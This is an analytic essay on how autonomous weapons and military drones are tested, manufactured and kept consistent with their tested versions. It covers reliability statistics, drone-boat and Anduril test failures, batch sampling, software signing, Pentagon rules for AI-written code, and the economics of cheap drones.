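If a fleet uses software from more than one maker, a fault in one company's code would stop only part of the fleet. In June 2025 the Pentagon was testing one model of drone boat with software from both Anduril and the defence contractor L3Harris, according to Isegoria's *The autonomy software wasn't supposed to be enabled* (2026), an extract from Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*. However, software from two companies may be poor at recognising the same targets if it was trained on the same footage. Boats with different software also have to work together, and each connection between them is another step that can fail.

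### How many trials are enough

Testing whole weapons avoids having to guess how the parts affect each other. Suppose a weapon succeeds in each trial with probability R. It gets through n independent trials without a failure with probability Rⁿ. Testers who want confidence C choose n so that a weapon no better than R would pass with a probability of at most 1 − C. Setting Rⁿ = 1 − C and taking logarithms gives:

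n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R)

To show with 95% confidence that a weapon's reliability R is at least 0.90, testers need 29 trials without a failure (n = ln(0.05)/ln(0.90) = 28.4, rounded up). They need more trials if they allow one failure.

| Reliability to demonstrate, at 95% confidence | Trials with no failure | Trials with one failure allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 29 | 46 |
| 0.99 | 299 | 473 |
| 0.999 | 2,995 | 4,742 |

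Each extra nine of reliability, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, multiplies the number of trials needed by about ten. The best possible score in Ukraine's September 2026 trial of guided drones, three hits out of three, would show with 95% confidence only that the drone hits more than 37% of the time.

"95% confidence" means that a weapon that is not good enough would pass the test no more than 5% of the time. It does not mean that a weapon that passes has a 95% chance of being good enough. If most of the designs tested are poor, many of those that pass will be poor too. Good weapons also often fail the test. One with a true reliability of 0.995, which fails half as often as a standard of 0.99 permits, would complete 299 trials without a failure only 22% of the time. A manufacturer that wants to be fairly sure of passing therefore has to build a weapon much more reliable than the standard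 requires.

### Where the assumptions fail

The formula assumes that the trials are independent and that testers draw them at random from the real conditions of use. Both conditions are hard to meet. If testers show the same scene to a fixed program 299 times, they will probably get the same answer 299 times and learn little more than they did from the first trial.

Trials that differ slightly may still share the weather, the terrain and the crew. Suppose testers run 300 trials over three days, 100 a day, and any two results from the same day have a correlation of 0.1. By a standard approximation, the 300 trials give as much information as 300/(1 + 99 × 0.1), or about 28, independent trials. The testers may believe they have demonstrated a reliability of 0.99 when they have demonstrated about 0.90.

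Learned software makes it harder to choose a representative sample. An engineer who tests a fuel pump at −20°C and +40°C can reasonably assume that it also works at +10°C. A neural network that recognises a tank in two images may fail on a third that looks to a person like something in between, so testers have no obvious way to divide the possible scenes into groups and test a few from each. Safety standards have also been slow to address open-ended environments. Putzer and Wozniak (2020) pointed out in *A Structured Approach to Trustworthy Autonomous/Cognitive Systems* that the main standards of the time implicitly assumed a closed environment.

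Strictly speaking, trial results apply only to the version tested, so a team that retrains its recognition software every month would need 299 new trials a month to keep demonstrating a reliability of 0.99. In practice, testers reuse some earlier results by arguing that an update could not have affected the parts they tested before. This argument is easy to defend for a new radio driver but much harder for a retrained network, in which any of the learned values may have changed.

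Some systems change even without an update. In *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) studied AI agents that pursue goals over many steps, use software tools and keep a memory. An agent that remembers earlier sessions can change between one week's test and the next. Repeated trials also reveal less about it, because each output becomes the next input, and a small early variation can change everything that follows. The researchers reviewed 240 documented testing practices and identified eight underlying assumptions, all of which hold less well for agents. Their review excludes simpler machine learning, such as a fixed classifier on an attack drone, so the finding applies mainly to decision-support systems. They recommend making narrower claims about what such a system can do and setting conditions under which the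 test evidence expires.

The most serious difficulty is the enemy. A weapon's average reliability depends on how often it meets each kind of condition. If condition i makes up a share wᵢ of encounters and the weapon's reliability in it is Rᵢ, then:

R = w₁R₁ + w₂R₂ + … + wₖRₖ

Suppose a drone succeeds 98% of the time against vehicles in the open and 60% of the time against partly hidden ones. On a test range where 5% of the vehicles are partly hidden, its reliability is 96%. If the enemy partly hides every vehicle, its reliability falls to 60%, although the drone hasn't changed. Random trials estimate average reliability over the conditions that testers chose, but an enemy using decoys, camouflage or jamming tries to make the conditions in which the drone performs worst the most common.

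Rare weaknesses are especially dangerous. A weakness that arises by chance in 1 encounter in 1,000 has about a three-in-four chance of not appearing in 299 trials, but an enemy who discovers it can try to reproduce it in every encounter with every copy of the weapon.

Jamming in Ukraine had this effect on several American drones. Anduril sent about 40 of its Ghost reconnaissance helicopters there early in the war, and they struggled to withstand Russian electronic warfare, according to Reuters' *U.S. defence firm Anduril faces setbacks from drone crashes*. A person with direct knowledge said that the company had misunderstood how terrain and satellite navigation jamming could disrupt flight plans. Anduril replied that "everyone was having problems" with jamming at the time, and that the updated model it delivered in December 2023 had solved these problems. Shield AI, another American company,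 spent eight months of 2024 reworking its V-BAT surveillance drone before it passed Ukrainian jamming tests (Fortune, 2025). The results of such tests are valid only until the jamming changes.

### Simulation and reliability growth

Testers use simulation to cover conditions they cannot stage. The Pentagon's independent test office, the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), acknowledges in its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) that live testing of every combat scenario is not feasible. The office wants testers to keep checking simulations against physical trials, and to plan those trials so that each yields as much information as possible.

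A computer can simulate a million engagements overnight, varying the weather, the approach and the number of decoys. This is a good way to find failures but a weaker way to show that there are none, because a million runs give a precise estimate only of how the weapon performs in the simulator. If the simulator gives the wrong result in a share d of encounters, the weapon's real reliability may be lower than the simulated figure by as much as d. To show with 95% confidence that d is below 1%, testers would need 299 live trials that all matched the simulation, and they use simulation to avoid running that many.

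This is somewhat too pessimistic about testing the physics. A live shot also gives a flight path, temperatures and a miss distance, so a few shots can expose a poor model of how a missile flies. They reveal much less about whether a recognition program will respond to a muddy, half-hidden truck as it did to a simulated one, or about what the enemy will try next.

Reliability-growth testing is a cycle in which engineers test a weapon until it fails, find the cause, fix it and test again. In many programmes the failure rate falls roughly as a power of the total test time T, a pattern that engineers call the Duane model:

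λ(T) ∝ T^(−α)

With α = 0.3, ten times as much testing halves the failure rate, but cutting the rate to a tenth takes about 2,000 times as much testing. The curve helps managers see whether a programme is on course. It cannot reveal faults that the test conditions never trigger, and it holds only if engineers keep finding and fixing faults as they did before. A fix may also introduce a new fault, so if a weapon fails on trial 200 and its makers change the software, they cannot simply count the 199 earlier successes towards the 299 they need.

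The US Navy's AARGM-ER, an air-launched missile that homes on enemy radars, shows how slow this can be. The Navy made two development shots in early 2022 and planned to begin formal operational testing in mid-2023, according to DOT&E's *Advanced Anti-Radiation Guided Missile* entry for that fiscal year. In fiscal 2024 it made one test shot, and software changes to fix earlier problems delayed the others, according to DOT&E's 2024 entry. The Navy also began flying the missile attached to an aircraft to check the new software. These flights are a cheap way to test the seeker, but they do not test launch or free flight.

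In fiscal 2025, only one of three shots succeeded, according to DOT&E's entry for that year, and the Navy delayed the rest until it had addressed the problems. In one of the two failures, range safety terminated the missile after release, FlightGlobal reports. The shots were meant to find faults and did so, but three are too few to show whether the design is reliable, since one success in three is compatible with a true reliability anywhere from about 2% to 86%.

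The Navy and the manufacturer, Northrop Grumman, announced another live-fire test in January 2026. The missile flew a demanding route without satellite navigation, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy and Northrop Grumman Conduct New AARGM-ER Live-Fire Test* (2026). At three shots a year, reaching 29 would take almost ten years even if every future shot succeeded. Each trial is harder to arrange because the missile's range exceeds what most test sites can accommodate. The Navy still aims to put the missile into service in 2026, according to TWZ's *Navy Still Pushing To Field New AARGM-ER Radar-Busting Missile This Year*, and does not expect formal operational testing to begin until after that.

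### The test record of drone boats and Anduril's drones

On 23 June 2025, a support boat was towing an autonomous boat out of a California harbour when the drone's engine started. The drone sped past the support boat and capsized it, throwing the captain into the water. The Navy said that the drone had received an "inadvertent command", according to DefenseScoop's *Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat*. In Manson's account on Isegoria, an operator on the dock had accidentally switched off the safety lock that kept the drone out of autonomy mode. In that mode, L3Harris's software had to keep the drone 80 metres from every other object, including the support boat it was tied to.

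The software may have been following its distance rule correctly when it pulled away, in which case no part was defective. The rule does not explain why the drone later turned back and advanced on the towboat, and the reason remains unclear. The programme added a physical button to block accidental commands and made the boats display their mode prominently. L3Harris replied that the operator did not work for the company, and that its software had proved able to control a mix of vehicles from different manufacturers.

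A few weeks later, in another test off California, one drone boat stalled and a second ran into it and vaulted over its deck. BlackSea and Saronic, which had built the two boats, declined to comment. Reuters obtained videos of the collision in August 2025. Citing one person with direct knowledge, it attributes both accidents to software failures and human error, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' own systems and the external autonomy software. The Pentagon unit that had acquired the technology then paused a contract with L3Harris worth nearly $20 million.

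In November 2025, the US Air Force released an Anduril Altius drone from an aircraft over Florida, and it nosedived 8,000 feet into the ground. A second Altius spiralled to earth in a separate test. Reuters also reports that a Ghost X, the updated version of Anduril's helicopter, spun out of control and crashed near soldiers during an exercise in Germany in January 2025. Anduril blamed the rotor and said it had fixed the problem. An Army spokesperson praised the Ghost X's performance in several climates but said its power management needed improvement in extreme cold.

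| System and date | Failures reported | Trials reported | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| AARGM-ER, fiscal 2025 | 2 | 3 | The Navy delayed later shots to address the problems |
| Boats running Lattice, May 2025 | More than a dozen boats idled | 1 launch of 30 boats | The Navy said it had handled the exercise safely |
| Boat running L3Harris software, June 2025 | 1 towboat capsized | No figure | L3Harris said the operator was not its employee |
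| BlackSea and Saronic boats, July 2025 | 1 stall and collision | No figure | Both companies declined to comment |
| Altius, November 2025 | 2 crashes | "Hundreds of tests", by Anduril's account | Anduril called the incidents "isolated examples" |

Only the missile's record includes both the successes and the failures over a defined series of trials. Anduril says the Altius has flown more than 2,000 hours, but it has not published the results, and Reuters could not determine how many flights failed. With no failures in 2,000 hours, the failure rate would be below 0.0015 an hour at 95% confidence, and a 4-hour flight would succeed at least 99.4% of the time. With 20 failures, that minimum would be only 94%. Flight hours are also a poor measure of launch reliability, because a drone that crashes on release adds almost nothing to the total. A launch fault can therefore go unnoticed in a record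 of many long, uneventful flights.

Two reports of success also leave out the number of attempts. OECD's *US Army Selects Anduril's AI Lattice Platform for Autonomous Counter-Drone Operations* (2025) reports that Lattice has intercepted drones in live fire. Seapower Magazine's *HII/MetalCraft Marine Autonomous ROMULUS USV with HII Autonomy* (2026) reports that the manufacturer HII announced in August 2026 that its Watcher drone boat had completed a Pentagon prototype project.

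Anduril's general defence is that failures in testing are natural and intentional, and that engineers learn from them. Its chief executive, Brian Schimpf, also told Semafor that established contractors were trying to knock the company down. The argument about testing is a sound account of reliability growth, since a programme that never breaks anything is probably not testing hard enough. But it suits a prototype better than a weapon already sold as ready for battle. Anduril had shipped Altius drones to Ukraine and Taiwan before the Florida crashes, and the Pentagon announced a further purchase on the day of the Air Force demonstration. If a new launch method caused the failures, they may have little bearing on the drones already in service. To find out, buyers would need the failure counts for each version and launch method.

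### Does a weapon have a reliability of its own?

Critics of autonomous weapons often argue that they are too unreliable at distinguishing soldiers from civilians to be lawful or moral. Wood's *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons* replies that reliability is a property of a weapon doing a particular task, in a particular place, with a particular user, rather than of the weapon alone.

Wood begins with the simplest measure of a rifle's reliability, how often it jams. A rifle that rarely jams in a laboratory will jam more often in a temperate forest, more often still in a tropical one, and perhaps most often in a sandy desert. A sandstorm can make it unreliable within an hour. Reliability also depends on the user, because a trained marine clears sand from the breech and a novice may not. No single number between 0 and 1 describes the rifle's reliability in all these cases.

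Wood's other example is the anti-radiation missile, a class that includes the AARGM-ER. Such a missile generally locks on to the strongest radio source in its field of view and cannot tell a civilian transmitter from a military radar. If a commander fires one where both are present and it destroys the civilian transmitter, Wood does not count this as a malfunction. The error was predictable, and the fault lies with the people who used the missile in the wrong place. Wood therefore thinks reliability assessments should guide decisions about where and how to use a weapon, but will rarely justify a verdict on a whole class of weapons.

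The rifle example is a convincing argument against a single reliability score, although engineers already define reliability "under stated conditions". It supports a weaker conclusion about autonomous weapons, because a marine can see a jam and clear it. Someone who has launched a missile usually cannot fix a fault, so they have to use their skill beforehand, in preparing the missile and choosing when and where to fire it. Even a careful choice can go wrong if a civilian transmitter switches on after launch.

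Whether the missile in the example is reliable also depends on the task. It is reliable at finding the strongest emitter but may be unreliable at hitting only military radars. Blaming the user is fair when the rule is simple enough for the user to foresee the mistake. With a neural network, the user has no simple rule from which to foresee that it will mistake a combine harvester for a tank. Wood replies that an opaque system can still be reliable, as a combat dog can be, but for a weapon the evidence would have to come from trials, with all the difficulties described above.

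Minimum standards can still be justified, because a standard can require a given reliability for a specific task, place and level of user training. For example, a buyer could require a drone to hold fire near civilians in at least 99% of encounters, in daylight and open country, with crews who have passed a set course. The buyer could also forbid its use elsewhere until someone has tested it there. Wood accepts that weapons must meet basic requirements of predictability and reliability. The argument refutes the case for a universal pass mark based on laboratory results, and it weakens the case for any ban justified only by the claim that autonomous weapons are unreliable in general.

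A reliability standard is also harder to meet when it applies to each context separately. Three kinds of terrain, day and night, jamming and no jamming, and expert and ordinary crews make 24 combinations. Demonstrating a reliability of 0.99 in each would take 7,176 trials in total without a failure. Testers need fewer trials if they assume, for example, that darkness reduces performance by a similar amount in every kind of terrain, but then they have to test that assumption. Where they cannot run enough trials, as with realistic encounters among civilians in a town, a strict standard would effectively ban the weapon's use.

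Wood would rather compare people using autonomous weapons with people using conventional ones. This comparison is fair, because a standard that no human crew could meet would be hard to defend, but it also requires many trials. To distinguish an error rate of 2% from one of 4%, with the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting the difference, testers would need about 1,140 trials with each type of weapon.

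## Manufacturing: keeping the fielded weapon the same as the tested one

Trial results apply to a production unit only if it matches the tested units in every respect that could affect the results. Engineers may have assembled the prototype by hand, chosen the best of ten cameras for it and spent a week adjusting it. Workers on an assembly line build each production unit in minutes, with parts that may come from another supplier, and a soldier is often the first person to fly it.

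Wartime growth makes it harder to keep the fielded weapon the same as the tested one. According to the Australian Army Research Centre, seven Ukrainian companies made about 5,000 drones a year in 2022, and more than 500 made 4.5 million first-person-view (FPV) drones in 2025. A pilot steers an FPV drone through goggles that display its camera feed. Most public evidence on wartime quality concerns human-controlled drones, but it is also relevant to autonomous weapons because manufacturers fit guidance modules to the same kinds of airframe.

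### Suppliers and the assembly line

A manufacturer qualifies a supplier by testing its parts and examining how it makes them. Inspectors then check each delivery, because a supplier that sent good parts last year may send different ones now. Euromaidan Press' *Ukrainian soldier says supplier swapped ordered drone batteries for cheaper cells* describes a 2026 case in which a Ukrainian unit wanted 240 lithium-polymer batteries for reconnaissance drones. An auto-parts company won the tender at $94.50 each, when the expected price was $156, and for a long time declined to provide a sample. The soldiers refused to pay for the whole order until they had checked the goods. The first battery they tested behaved abnormally, so they cut off its wrapping and, by one soldier's account, found ordinary lithium-ion cells, which reading the label alone would not have revealed.

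A bad production process can ruin good parts. Some drones trail a thin optical fibre that carries the pilot's commands and is immune to jamming. According to Ukrainska Pravda's *Drone shortages and severed links* (2026), winding the fibre onto its spool is the hardest stage of production, because a kink or too much tension ruins the fibre. Most winding machines in Ukraine are homemade, and workers have to recalibrate them for each new drone model. Even a momentary power cut can force a company to reject a whole batch. One crew commander described a vehicle making three or four runs under fire to deliver drones that turned out to be defective.

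Process control means measuring the process itself, so that workers can correct it before it produces many defects. Suppose the tension on a winding machine averages 100 units with a standard deviation of 2, and a spool is defective if the tension exceeds 110. Workers stop the machine whenever a reading is below 94 or above 106, which happens by chance about once in 370 readings. If wear shifts the average to 104, about one reading in six will exceed 106, so workers will probably notice within a few spools. With the average at 104, only about one spool in 740 is defective, so inspectors looking for bad spools might not find the first one for days.

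Each drone's sensors also need calibration. A camera mounted one degree off its axis points about 17 metres to the side at a distance of 1 kilometre. The drone would fly normally and might recognise every vehicle in a bench test, but it could still place a vehicle on the wrong side of its permitted area's boundary. Workers can find the error by pointing each camera at a target in a known position, as long as someone also checks the test rig.

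### What a sample can show

Workers can switch on every finished drone and check its video, but they can't detonate every warhead. When a test is destructive or expensive, they test a sample from each batch, or lot, and accept or reject the whole batch based on the result.

Suppose 2% of the units in a large batch are defective and inspectors test 20 at random. The probability that all 20 are good and the batch passes is 0.98²⁰, or about 67%. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one defect, the inspectors would need to test 149 units. The same formula gives the number of trials needed in a reliability test.

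| Share of batch that is defective | Batch passes with a sample of 20 | Batch passes with a sample of 149 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 90% | 47% |
| 2% | 67% | 5% |
| 5% | 36% | 0.05% |
| 10% | 12% | Almost never |

The small sample is useful mainly for catching very bad batches. The larger one rejects most batches with 2% defects, but also about half of those with only 0.5%, and a destructive test would use up 149 weapons per batch.

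Fire Point, which makes Ukraine's FP-2 strike drone, buys its warheads from other companies. Its chief designer, Denis Shtilerman, has described cutting open every twentieth warhead to check the batch, according to Defence Blog's *Ukraine’s top drone commander calls out warhead quality problems*. Testing a fixed fraction protects large batches much better than small ones. If 2% of the warheads are defective, inspectors who open 50 from a batch of 1,000 will find nothing wrong about 35% of the time, compared with 81% for those who open 10 from a batch of 200.

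Testing a sample also checks only what the test measures. Robert Brovdi, who commands Ukraine's drone forces, complained in 2026 that they had used six FP-2s with 100-kilogram warheads to destroy a Russian command post when two should have been enough, and called this a constant problem. Cutting a warhead open may show that its charge was badly filled, but not how much of a building it would bring down. According to Shtilerman, the military required the warhead to pierce 15 centimetres of concrete with its casing intact. A warhead could presumably do that and still have a weaker blast than Brovdi expected. The strike suggests that makers and users may have had different ideas of what a good warhead was, though one strike, judged against the commander's own estimate, does not give a defect rate.

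A sample is also less informative about the production line when the manufacturer chooses it. The Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense, is buying small attack drones through the Drone Dominance Program, a series of competitions called Gauntlets. The department says each company brought 20 drones to one qualifying event, and ExecutiveGov reports that the rules for Gauntlet II required 120. If 2% of a company's drones were defective, increasing a random sample from 20 to 120 would cut the chance of seeing no defect from 67% to 9%. But a company can choose its best drones for a competition or build them specially, so the buyer has to draw units at random from later deliveries to learn about the production line.

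### Records and reports from the front

Suppose a maker has delivered 10,000 drones, and 400 of them contain radio receivers from one faulty batch. If the maker has recorded which parts, software version and calibration results belong to each serial number, it can recall those 400. Otherwise it has to check all 10,000 or leave the faulty ones in service.

Records are useful only if somebody reports the failures, and the failures of attack drones are hard to investigate because the drones normally destroy themselves. A carmaker can remove a broken part and examine it, but the maker of an attack drone often has only a video recording and the crew's account. If the drone lost its radio link and continued on its own, the video may stop before the failure. A poorly calibrated camera, a decoy and a software fault can then all lead to the same report, that the drone flew off and did not hit anything.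 An onboard recorder would not help much unless it survived and somebody could retrieve it.

Crews also modify the drones they receive. In November 2026, RBC-Ukraine's *Військові мають воювати, а не доробляти дрони за виробників* reported Lika Volovych's view that crews should not have to re-solder and reconfigure drones. Volovych is a veteran who leads battle support at the company NOCTIS. Ukrainian units used to receive fibre spools, drones and ground stations separately. An officer told Ukrainska Pravda that soldiers "glued, soldered and improvised", and that many of the drones crashed for no obvious reason. Once a crew has changed a drone, the factory's records no longer match it, so the maker can't tell whether a crash came from the design, the assembly line or the crew's changes.

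Stopping crews from making changes could leave weapons vulnerable to new jamming, which may appear sooner than a factory can respond. Амеліна (2026), writing on the Ukrainian news site LB.ua, describes how quickly makers can introduce changes as one of the key advantages on the battlefield. A reasonable compromise is to let crews make a few tested adjustments, such as changing a radio frequency, and have them record each one.

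### Technical integrity: the same problem with an adversary

Quality control looks for accidental differences between the tested weapon and the fielded one, while technical integrity concerns deliberate ones. Random sampling is much less effective at catching deliberate differences, because a saboteur may alter only a few units or hide the change from the usual tests. The safeguards therefore have to protect every unit, and each covers a different part of the weapon's history.

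Signing software lets a weapon detect whether its code has changed since the maker approved it. The maker's computer calculates a short fingerprint of the approved software and signs it with a secret key. Before running the software, the weapon calculates the fingerprint again and checks the signature with a matching public key. Changing even one character of the code changes the fingerprint, so the check fails and the weapon does not start. Makers can sign a neural network's learned values or a list of permitted targets in the same way. A signature shows only that the maker approved the software, which may still have faults.

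The scheme also depends on the key remaining secret. Cools and Maathuis list secure storage and transmission of keys among the unsolved difficulties for autonomous weapons, and note that much software is insecure because its specification omitted security. Controlled access limits how many people can use the key or change the code, the training data or the target list, and a log records who did so. If each change needs two people's approval, one dishonest or careless employee can't make it alone. Access controls also matter in the field. *Risks and Control Measures for Building Trustworthy Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a 2025 review by Maathuis and Cools, recommends encryption and secure authentication so that outsiders can't hijack a drone or impersonate its operator.

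Training data needs separate protection, because wrong labels can cause a network to learn the wrong thing without any change to its code. Developers can record where each image came from and who labelled it, have a second person check a sample of the labels, and fingerprint the finished dataset so that later alterations show up. These measures are less conclusive than a signature on code, because the fingerprint shows only that the data has not changed since the check, and the check covered only a sample.

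Trusted components are parts whose origin and handling the buyer can trace. RUSI (2025), a British defence institute, found that Chinese flight controllers, motors and sensors are ubiquitous in small drones. Ukraine has drastically reduced its imports from China but still depends on it for key components that are hard to replace in sufficient quantity at an acceptable price (Fulco, *Ukrajina smanjuje zavisnost od kineskih dronova, ali ključni nedostaci i dalje postoje*). A part's country of origin is not evidence of tampering. A buyer who can't replace everything should probably start with the flight controller, because it runs software, while a motor without electronics offers little to tamper with.

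Seals and sensors can show that somebody has opened a weapon in storage, and a check at start-up can show that its software has changed. Soldiers can then set the affected weapons aside, though the damage remains. Tamper detection also conflicts with field repair. A drone that locks itself when somebody opens its case is harder to sabotage, but a crew that opens it to replace a broken antenna can no longer use it.

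### When a change makes old test evidence invalid

Manufacturers have to change their products, if only because suppliers run out of parts. Change control is the rule that nobody alters a design, part, supplier or process without recording the change, working out which test results it could affect, and repeating those tests.

| Change | Evidence that probably survives | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|---|
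| Battery from a new supplier | Warhead, accuracy of recognition on stored images | Range, cold weather, behaviour at low charge |
| New camera | Airframe, warhead, radio | Calibration, recognition, lock-on range |
| Retrained recognition model | Airframe, warhead, radio | All recognition tests, including holding fire near civilians |
| New radio | Accuracy of recognition on stored images | Jamming, loss of link, interference with other parts |

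The word "probably" appears in the middle column because parts affect one another. Suppose a new battery's voltage drops more sharply in the cold, which slows the onboard computer. The software then analyses ten frames a second instead of thirty, and loses track of a moving vehicle that it could follow before. Someone who tested the battery and the software separately would have approved both. A few flights with the complete weapon are therefore worthwhile even after a change that looks harmless.

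A retrained model's overall score can hide new errors. Suppose the old version classified 950 of 1,000 test images correctly and the new one classifies 960 correctly. The new version may have corrected 30 old mistakes and made 20 new ones. If those 20 are ambulances that only the new version mistakes for targets, the update has made the weapon less suitable for use near civilians. Testers should therefore run both versions on the same images and examine every image that only the new version gets wrong. Developers must also keep these images out of the training data, or the new version may do well on them only because it was trained on them.

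A series of small changes is harder to judge than one large change. Each may seem too minor to require new trials, but after a dozen the weapon may have little in common with the version that testers flew. One remedy is to compare each new version with the last one that went through full trials, rather than with the version just before it.

The Drone Dominance Program makes it harder to keep the fielded weapon the same as the tested one. Its companies revise their designs in weekly or monthly cycles, and the Pentagon intends to buy more than 200,000 drones by January 2028, according to 2026 testimony to the Senate Armed Services Committee. The British company Skycutter entered the Shrike 10-F, a drone it developed with the Ukrainian maker SkyFall. The two companies redesigned it to remove all Chinese components, as the programme requires, according to Axios' *U.K.-Ukraine duo beats Americans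 at their own drone game* (2026). SkyFall makes about 123,000 drones a month, so its products may have a long combat record. That record would still be evidence about the airframe and how crews use it, but much weaker evidence about the replacement electronics.

Shortages also give a company that is behind on deliveries an obvious reason to accept a similar motor in place of one it can't get. *Component Shortages Slow FPV Deliveries From Drone Dominance Gauntlet 1 Winners*, in Inside Unmanned Systems, reports that by 25 August 2026 the winners of the first Gauntlet had delivered 13,440 of the 22,320 drones on order, and only three of the 11 companies had finished.

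### The Pentagon's rules for software written with AI

AI can now change a weapon's software faster than people can read it. The Department of War's *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026), an instruction that took effect on 8 September 2026, encourages using AI to write software and sets rules for checking the result. It covers both weapons and office software.

AI-generated code counts as "unverified input" under the instruction. A person must review and approve any AI-generated change to safety- or security-critical functions. All AI-generated code, including automated tests, must go through the same or similar review and security testing as human-written code. Reviewers must check for safety implications, logical errors and subtle bugs before adding the code to the product. Developers remain fully accountable for code they produce with AI. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon sets procedures for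 AI-assisted software development*, takes this to suggest that personnel could be in trouble if things go badly.

The instruction also requires developers to keep a list of the software's components and a verifiable history of how they built it, and to protect it from tampering during creation and distribution. They must record which AI models and significant datasets they used to generate or test it. If a coding model is later found to make a particular mistake, these records should show which products to check, as a batch number does when a receiver is faulty.

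For systems that themselves use AI, officials must set measurable performance benchmarks, verify before deployment that the systems meet them, and keep monitoring performance in operation. The evidence has to come from tests because code review reveals little about how a neural network will behave. A reviewer can read a line of code and see that it compares a position with a boundary, but can't tell from millions of learned values how the network will respond to an ambulance. Monitoring will be difficult for a drone that flies once, out of radio contact.

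These rules are sensible but have some gaps. Somebody has to decide which functions are critical to safety, and this may not be obvious in a weapon, since an error in a map display can lead an operator to draw the attack boundary in the wrong place. Research and prototype software is exempt until it moves into acquisition or operational use, so developers may have no record of how AI generated the oldest parts of a product. The instruction calls for continuous testing rather than a final check, along with periodic independent government tests of cyber security. It does not specify how large a change must be before earlier trial results are no longer valid, and it refers testers to other Pentagon rules on how to run trials. Programmes can also apply for exceptions.

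### Cheap drones in large numbers

These controls cost money, and some of that money may be wasted on a weapon that flies for 20 minutes and explodes. The KSE Institute (2025), a Ukrainian research centre, notes that Pentagon policy now classes small drones as consumables. Oliverio (2026) reports in *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says* that the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, asked in October 2026 for $50 billion to expand production of autonomous and robotic systems.

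The case for accepting lower reliability is that cheaper drones can score more hits for the same money. Suppose $1 million buys 20 drones that work 95% of the time or 50 that work 70% of the time. On average, the first group contains 19 working drones and the second 35. If enemy defences let one working drone in ten through, the better drones score an average of 1.9 hits and the cheaper ones 3.5. That rate is realistic for long-range attacks. Militarnyi's *Around 10% of Strike Drones Reach Targets After Penetrating Russian Air Defenses* reports RUSI's finding that about 10% of drones reach their targets when they saturate or break through Russian air defences. Because the defences affect both groups equally, the group with more working drones per dollar scores more hits. Larger numbers may also exhaust the defenders' ammunition.

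By the same arithmetic, though, better quality is often worth paying for. *I Fought in Ukraine and Here's Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck* (Jajcay, 2025) gives figures from six months on a Ukrainian FPV team in 2024 and 2025. About a quarter of the drones had a fault that prevented take-off, most often in the radio receiver or video transmitter. Of the sorties flown, 43% succeeded, enemy jamming brought down 31%, and in about 10% the drone hit the target but the warhead did not explode. If the crew could repair none of the faulty drones, then out of every 100 delivered, about 32 succeeded, about 23 fell to jamming and about 25 never took off, so the team lost roughly as many drones to bad workmanship and bad parts as to jamming.

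If every drone had taken off and every warhead had exploded, about 53 in 100 drones would have succeeded instead of 32. With 64% more hits, the army could have paid up to 64% more per drone without raising the cost of a hit. Jajcay blames countless assembly lines that use cheap parts from dubious suppliers. These figures come from one team, whose suppliers may have been unusually bad.

Evidence about other products is less exact. In September 2026 NAUDI, a Ukrainian defence industry association, asked the government to require quality control in a purchase of hundreds of thousands of fibre-optic drones (Шевчук 2026, *Непридатні для фронту*). It warned that under the existing terms the army might get the cheapest drones, which would be unfit for combat. NAUDI represents manufacturers, some of whom would presumably gain if cheaper rivals lost orders. A Ukrainian forensic expert told the Kyiv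 Post that component shortages and cost-cutting had lowered the quality of Russia's Shahed attack drones, and Tom's Hardware relays a report that their strike effectiveness has declined since October 2025. Both judgements come from observers outside the Russian factories, and better Ukrainian defences could also explain fewer hits.

The calculation of hits per dollar leaves out wrongful attacks, which are the most serious failures. If a drone doesn't take off, the army loses money and can launch another, but a second launch can't undo an attack on a bus. Suppose the expensive drone attacks something it shouldn't in 0.1% of launches and the cheap one in 1%. The 20 expensive drones would then make 0.02 wrongful attacks on average and the 50 cheap ones 0.5, which is 25 times as many. Buying more drones makes up for missed targets but also increases the number of wrongful attacks. Duds are dangerous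 too, because 100 sorties like those of Jajcay's team would leave about ten unexploded warheads on the ground.

Buyers can therefore set two limits, a loose one for failing to hit the target and a strict one for attacking the wrong thing. A maker might save money on the motors and frame and spend it on the camera, the arming mechanism and the software that controls whether the weapon attacks. Some parts will fall under both limits, since a weak battery may only shorten the flight or may disrupt the computer that enforces the boundary.

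Cheap drones can be tested in large numbers, an advantage their defenders could make more of. The Pentagon planned to spend about $150 million on 30,000 drones after the first Gauntlet, or $5,000 each, according to DefenseScoop (2026). To show with 95% confidence that a drone makes a wrongful attack in fewer than one encounter in 1,000, testers would need 2,995 encounters without a wrongful attack. Even if every trial used up a drone, the drones would cost about $15 million, or 1.4% of the programme's $1.1 billion budget, and a drone that correctly holds fire can fly again. No buyer could afford that many shots with a large missile. Staging thousands of realistic encounters with civilians would be harder than paying for the drones.

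## Whether makers are honest about what the weapon can do

Buyers rely on a weapon's makers, whom they may never meet, to report failed tests, known limits and late changes honestly. Some philosophers argue that soldiers also need something like integrity from the weapon itself.

### Can a weapon have integrity?

Roff and Danks (2018) argue in *Trust but Verify* that soldiers trust a rifle or a truck because it is predictable, but trust a comrade because they understand that person's values, beliefs and dispositions, and can therefore guess what the comrade will do in a situation new to them both. In a set of slides, *How to (Not) Trust an Autonomous Weapons System*, they call these thin trust and thick trust. Thin trust means knowing what the other will do and works only in familiar contexts, while thick trust means knowing why and extends to new ones.

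Roff and Danks have in mind a weapon that can recognise a change in its surroundings and make plans that go beyond its immediate goal. Thin trust in such a weapon is hard to achieve, because the weapon may do something new even in a familiar place. Thick trust is also hard, because soldiers are unlikely to know why the weapon acts as it does, and human ideas of belief and desire need not apply to it, especially if it learns. Soldiers will therefore trust a weapon less the more autonomous it is, which Roff and Danks call paradoxical.

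They suggest three remedies and think armies may need all of them. One soldier could specialise as the weapon's handler, as some do with military dogs. The weapon could train with the whole unit, starting in boot camp or on low-stakes missions. And the military could change how it develops and buys weapons, so that everyone involved understands the weapons and their uses.

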